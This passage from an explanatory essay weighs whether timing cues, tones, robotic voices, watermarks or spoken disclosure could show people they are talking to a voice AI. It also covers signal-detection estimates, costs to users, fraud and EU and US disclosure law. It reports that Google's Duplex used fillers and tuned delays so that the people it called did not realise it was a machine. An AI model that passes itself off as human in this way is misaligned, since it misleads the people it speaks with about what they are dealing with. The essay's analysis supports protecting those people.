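A result close to zero would also be informative. With 900 people per group and *r* = 0.8, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, so the experimenter could rule out larger average effects for that topic and system. Quick replies might still help with some messages and hurt with others, just as the effect of a female-sounding voice depended on the argument being made. Detecting a 2-point difference in the effect of quick replies between two types of message would take about four times as many people, or 3,600 in each group.

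## Whether timing cues could protect users

Nobody yet knows how much human-like timing adds to a voice AI's influence, but a company or a government could still use timing to protect people. A *timing cue* is a feature of when a system speaks that signals something to the user, such as that it is a machine. Such a cue might remind people what they are talking to or give them time to think before they act. A gap of 1 second is longer than most gaps between people, so it might work as a reminder, but it leaves little time to reconsider a bank transfer.

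### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings, by playing recordings of its calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the people who answered apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine.

Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex* that people expect an instant reply to something simple such as "hello?". Duplex could then bypass its main model and answer in under 100 ms, usually with a more hesitant reply. Google sometimes added delay after a really complex sentence because this made the conversation feel more natural. Duplex also said "hmm" and "uh", partly to show that it was still processing.

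The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused Google of adding sounds like "uh" to deceive the person on the line. Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* points out that the recordings contained no spoken disclosure and no *earcon*, a short sound with a set meaning. Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product, although a spokesperson said the company did not yet know how it would sound, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. Google did not promise to change the system's timing or remove the "uh"s.

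### Four timing cues

The simplest cue is a fixed minimum delay. The system prepares its reply as fast as it can, then holds it until, say, 1,000 ms after the user stopped speaking. The rule would hardly affect the many cascaded systems that are already slower than that, but it would change full-duplex models a good deal. A "mhmm" that arrives a second late doesn't work as a backchannel, so the rule would have to exempt backchannels or in effect ban them.

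The system could use the extra time to keep listening. If someone said "Can I take these tablets", stopped for 700 ms to read a label and then carried on, the system would not interrupt them.

A second option is to play a tone before each reply. If a 150 ms tone started 200 ms after the user finished speaking, the reply could still begin at 350 ms. People are more likely to notice a tone than a slightly long gap, and a human speaker has no reason to make one. But users would have to learn what the tone means, and telephones already use tones for other purposes. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, accepts that tones can help people recognise an AI, particularly people with impaired vision, but does not consider tones alone sufficient.

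Developers could also stop their systems from producing simulated fillers and backchannels. This removes a misleading signal, but it does little to identify a machine, because people often speak without fillers too. Suppose, as an invented figure, that people use a filler in one turn out of five. The chance of hearing none in four turns is then

0.8⁴ = 41%,

so four turns without an "um" would be only weak evidence of a machine. Jacka and colleagues' game players did not find a hesitant agent detectably more human than a fluent one either, which suggests that removing fillers might not make a system seem much less human.

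The rule would also need to define "simulated". "Let me check that" is accurate if the system really is searching for something, and it explains the wait to the user. An "um" before a sentence the system has already finished writing has no such justification. A sensible rule would allow the first and forbid the second, but an outsider listening to a call could rarely tell whether the system was still working.

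The fourth option is to pause only before high-stakes requests, such as those for money, a password or a signature, to give people time to think. Designers call this *positive friction*, a small, deliberate slowdown that interrupts an automatic response. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* reviews research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct from incorrect advice and rely less on AI. In one study of a related technique, highlighting doubtful passages in a text, readers skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much.

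A silent pause before a request would give the user nothing to think about, because the user would not know what was coming. The system should either announce the request first ("I'm going to ask for your card number, and you don't have to give it") or make the request and then wait several seconds before accepting an answer. Developers would also have to decide which requests count as high-stakes, and a company that profits from quick agreement has a reason to count only a few.

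### How well a delay could identify a machine

*Signal detection theory* describes how well an observer can tell two things apart when the evidence for them overlaps. Suppose that gaps before human replies average 200 ms with a standard deviation of 400 ms, and that gaps before machine replies average 1,000 ms with the same standard deviation. The separation between them, written *d*′, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

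*d*′ = (1,000 − 200) / 400 = 2.

A listener who has heard one gap does best to guess "machine" if it lasted longer than 600 ms, halfway between the human and machine averages. That cutoff is one standard deviation from each average. About 16% of a normal distribution lies beyond one standard deviation on a given side, so the listener would misjudge about 16% of people and 16% of machines.

Averaging the gaps over more turns reduces the error. With four independent gaps, the average has a standard deviation of 400 / √4 = 200 ms, so the 600 ms cut-off is two standard deviations from each mean and the error is about 2%.

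The calculation assumes an ideal listener who knows both averages and measures each gap exactly. It also assumes that the gaps are independent of one another, that both sets follow a normal distribution with equal spread, that people and machines are equally common, and that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The table shows how the error changes when we alter one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Error after one turn | Error after four turns |
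|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Gaps in the same conversation correlate at 0.3 | 16% | 7% |
| Standard deviation of 661 ms, as in Heldner and Edlund's Dutch recordings | 27% | 11% |
| Machine average of 600 ms | 31% | 16% |
| Machine average of 390 ms, Google's figure for Gemini 4 Live | 41% | 32% |

The gaps are likely to be correlated, because some people talk slowly and some questions in a conversation are hard. The mix of callers also matters. If one caller in ten is a machine, only 37% of the callers a listener flags by applying the 600 ms rule to a single gap will be machines.

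Real users would do even worse because they are paying attention to the conversation rather than its timing. Skantze and Irfan's participants did not reliably notice a difference of more than a second. Few people know the average gap between turns in their own language, let alone a machine's, and a poor connection also lengthens the gaps before human replies.

A strict minimum delay would work better than a higher average. In the example, some machine replies still come quickly, but if every machine waited at least 1,000 ms, one quicker reply would show that the speaker was a person. In Heldner and Edlund's recordings, 5–18% of speaker changes took longer than a second, depending on the language. If gaps were independent, at most 0.18⁴, or 0.1%, of people would be that slow four times in a row. Listeners would still have to judge accurately whether a gap lasted a second, and if some machines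 ignored the rule, a quick reply would no longer show that the speaker was a person.

Listeners would also be more likely to mistake someone for a machine if that person stammers, is speaking a second language, or types their words into a device that speaks for them. People who use such a device both leave long gaps and have a synthetic voice, so strangers might hang up on them.

### Whether a delay would raise trust

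The main objection to an added delay is that users may take it for thought. Waits of 9 seconds made a text assistant's answers seem more thoughtful than waits of 2 seconds did. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* also cites research on image generators, whose users often took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was "thinking harder" and sometimes rated identical results as better after one. In another experiment it cites, showing "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust. A legally required delay might therefore make voice AI more believable, and a developer could present it as a sign of care.

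One reply is that those delays were much longer than the ones a voice rule would impose. Lavnikevich's small experiment with spoken answers also does not support the idea that a delay in speech would make listeners more likely to believe an answer.

A defender of the delay could also argue that if the wait is constant, users may learn that it doesn't reflect effort, since the system takes as long to return a greeting as to explain a tax rule. This is plausible, but users might come to distrust the system instead, since Efendić and colleagues found that the penalty for a slow algorithm grew with experience. Lower trust doesn't protect users if it applies equally to right and wrong answers, because they could be harmed by ignoring a correct warning about two medicines.

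The developer could explain the delay, for example by telling users that it marks the speaker as an AI. Users would then learn that they are talking to an AI mostly from the explanation, so the developer could keep the explanation and drop the delay.

The objection probably overstates the risk that a 1-second delay would raise trust, but it identifies a real weakness in using an unexplained delay to label a voice as AI. A second of silence can suggest thought, reluctance, a poor connection or a machine, and Google used extra delay to make Duplex sound *more* natural.

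### Cues that do not depend on timing

Spoken disclosure has no such ambiguity. The European Commission's example, "This is an AI-powered assistant", takes about 2 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Lengthening the gap before each reply from 0.2 seconds to 1 second would add more time than that by the third reply.

Disclosure also has weaknesses. Someone who joins a call late will miss a statement made at the start, and others may forget it. Disclosure gives people a fact they can use, but knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't stop them from responding to its timing. Gnewuch and colleagues told all the students in their study that they were chatting with a bot, and reply speed still changed how much social presence many of them felt.

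In the essay *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, on the blog Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs use a *ring modulator* so that listeners can recognize them by voice. A ring modulator multiplies the voice's sound wave by a low, steady tone, which makes the voice buzz. Film and television producers used the effect for robots, including the Daleks in *Doctor Who*, so many people already associate it with machines. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. They produced their audio samples with a 50-line program.

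They argue that this effect is better than a spoken label because it works in any language and in a clip only a second long. Unlike a delay, it also works in a voicemail or a short recording of a machine, where there is no gap before a reply. They expect speech to remain intelligible, but some readers who commented on the essay disagreed. Several thought the samples sounded like a bad connection, and one with imperfect hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand. A handful of comments is weak evidence, but a company could easily test both complaints before adopting the effect.

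SynthID, a watermarking technology from Google DeepMind, marks audio with a signal that software can detect but people can't hear. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding this watermark to supported audio from GPT-Live, in ChatGPT and in the version for developers.

The watermark doesn't help someone during a conversation, because checking it requires uploading a file to OpenAI's tool, which looks only for signals from OpenAI's own products. OpenAI accepts in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that no detection method is foolproof and that a missing mark doesn't settle where a file came from. A watermark is more useful afterwards, for instance to a journalist who has received a suspicious recording. A telephone could in principle check for one during a call and display a warning, but the mark would have to survive the network's compression, and phone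 makers would need access to every developer's detector.

### Comparing the cues

No published experiments appear to test the four timing cues as warnings, so the entries in this table are judgements based on related evidence.

| Cue | Would people notice it? | Does it mean "machine"? | After people get used to it | Main cost | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay of 1 s | Often not | Not reliably | Becomes the expected pace | Slower conversation | Anyone who controls the system |
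| Tone before each reply | Yes | Once people learn it | Probably fades | Irritation | Anyone who controls the system |
| No simulated fillers or backchannels | Rarely | Only weakly | Little to get used to | Waits feel longer | Developers who call their fillers genuine |
| Pause at high-stakes requests | Yes, if announced | No, but it gives time to think | Should last if rare | A few slower requests | Companies that define "high-stakes" narrowly |
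| Spoken disclosure | Yes | Yes | Reminders may fade | About 2 s | Callers who want to deceive |
| Robotic voice | Yes, if strong | Usually | Probably lasts | Harder or less pleasant to hear | Anyone with an unmodified voice generator |
| Inaudible watermark | No | Only to software | Unaffected | Little for the user | Anyone who uses an unmarked system or removes the mark |

Habituation is the hardest criterion to assess. The European Commission warns that people can stop noticing disclosures, which it compares to "banner blindness" on websites, and advises providers to adapt them to the context. A cue that occurs with every reply is the most at risk of going unnoticed. But people who stop noticing a tone may still know that they are talking to a machine, so habituation matters less for an assistant that someone uses every day than for calls from strangers.

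Spoken disclosure is clearly the best of these options for telling people that they are talking to a machine, and a timing cue could only supplement it. The pause at high-stakes requests is the most promising timing cue because it does something that disclosure can't. It would also add the least delay of the four, since most conversations would never trigger it.

### Costs to users and companies

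People have good reasons to like fast systems. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* cites old rules of thumb that a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate and one within 1 second doesn't interrupt a person's train of thought. A 1-second minimum would put every reply at or beyond that second limit. In a study of interactive charts, an extra 500 ms per action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer observations. A tutor or translator that lags by a second could hinder people in a similar way, although using charts is different from conversation. GPT-Live can translate live speech, and a minimum delay would make it worse at that without protecting anyone.

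People who stammer, have trouble finding words or are learning the language need more time, and systems that cut in during pauses are a particular nuisance for them. A minimum delay of 1 second would help a little, but the system would still interrupt someone who stops for 3 seconds to find a word, and everyone else would wait longer for no benefit. These users need a system that better judges when they have finished, or a waiting time they can set themselves.

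Other cues would burden different groups of users. Blind users may depend on voice more than others do, so a slower system would inconvenience them more, whereas a tone could help them. A distorted voice would be hardest on people with hearing loss. A ban on simulated fillers would remove a feature that makes waits feel shorter and that most people in the virtual-reality experiment preferred.

A company is unlikely to add a delay on its own, because voice AI companies already compete on timing and a slower system would give customers a reason to leave. Research cited in the same paper on latency found that web search users prefer the faster of two pages even when the content is identical. A minimum delay would therefore probably need a law or an industry-wide agreement. Competition is less of an obstacle to a pause before a payment, which a bank might well adopt to reduce fraud.

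### Fraud

Fraudsters would not comply with any of this. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge the problem but argue that most AI speech will come through the major companies' products, where a standard could still work. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to inform people who use ordinary assistants, but it does not help someone whose caller is pretending to be a bank.

A widely used cue could even make fraud slightly easier. Take an invented group of 100 callers, of whom 80 are people, 15 are honest machines and 5 are fraudulent machines. A caller chosen at random has a 5% chance of being a fraudulent machine. If all the honest machines adopt a cue, a caller *without* the cue has a chance of

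5 / 85 = 5.9%.

When a listener hears no cue, the caller is more likely to be human (94% instead of 80%) but no less likely to be a fraudulent machine, so the listener would be mistaken to relax. The public would have to be told that the cue identifies honest machines and that its absence does not rule out a fraudulent one.

Enforcement is weak as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports 4.2 billion automated calls to people in the United States in April 2026, many of them legal. It cites research that a large share of the illegal ones, and perhaps most, come from overseas. The system that American telephone companies use to authenticate calls checks the caller's number but cannot show whether the speaker is an AI. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the telecommunications regulator referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department,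 which actively pursued payment in two.

### What the law requires

The main rule in the European Union is Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, delayed only the requirement to add machine-readable marks such as watermarks, giving providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

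Article 50 sets no minimum gap and does not mention fillers. Providers can choose how to inform people, as long as the information is clear and comes no later than the first interaction. For voice systems, the European Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start. One prominent notice will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice and AI companions. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. An inaudible watermark alone doesn't satisfy the duty to inform people, although it can help satisfy the separate duty to mark generated audio.

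Timing could matter slightly when a provider claims that no notice is needed because users can obviously tell they are talking to a machine. In judging such claims, the Commission considers speech patterns and whether the voice sounds robotic or human, so a slow, flat system would have a slightly better claim than GPT-Live. But the Commission limits the exception to cases with almost no doubt, and a 1-second gap could hardly remove enough doubt to qualify. The guidelines would also cover a system like Duplex, since an AI agent that telephones a salon has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is calling for.

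A system that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful in other respects. Article 5 of the Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A regulator could perhaps apply that ban to timing designed to rush people into a seriously harmful decision, though the provision doesn't single out timing.

US federal rules focus on consent and identification. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them generally need prior consent, and their messages must identify who is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. Neither requirement makes callers mention AI.

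Later in 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed to change that. According to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*, callers would have had to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of the call, and people with disabilities who use AI to speak would have been exempt from the restrictions on artificial-voice calls. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the disclosure rule. Its draft order for a meeting on 30 September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would change how people withdraw consent and when banks can send fraud alerts, but the order's summary lists no rule on AI voices. H.R. 1027, a bill in Congress that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person, had not become law as of May 2026.

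State laws add other duties. California's bot law, passed in 2018, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A bot that discloses what it is does not break this law. The law concerns online communication, so it may not apply to an ordinary telephone call. California's companion-chatbot law of 2025 requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are children. New York's law on AI companions requires a spoken or written notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one.

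As passed, these state laws regulate what a system must disclose and, in some cases, how often. Like Article 50 and the FCC's rules, they leave developers free to choose how quickly the system replies and whether it says "um". A voice assistant could therefore answer in 0.2 seconds, murmur "mhmm" while the user talks and hesitate before bad news. The company running it could still meet its disclosure duties with one sentence at the start and any reminders the law requires.
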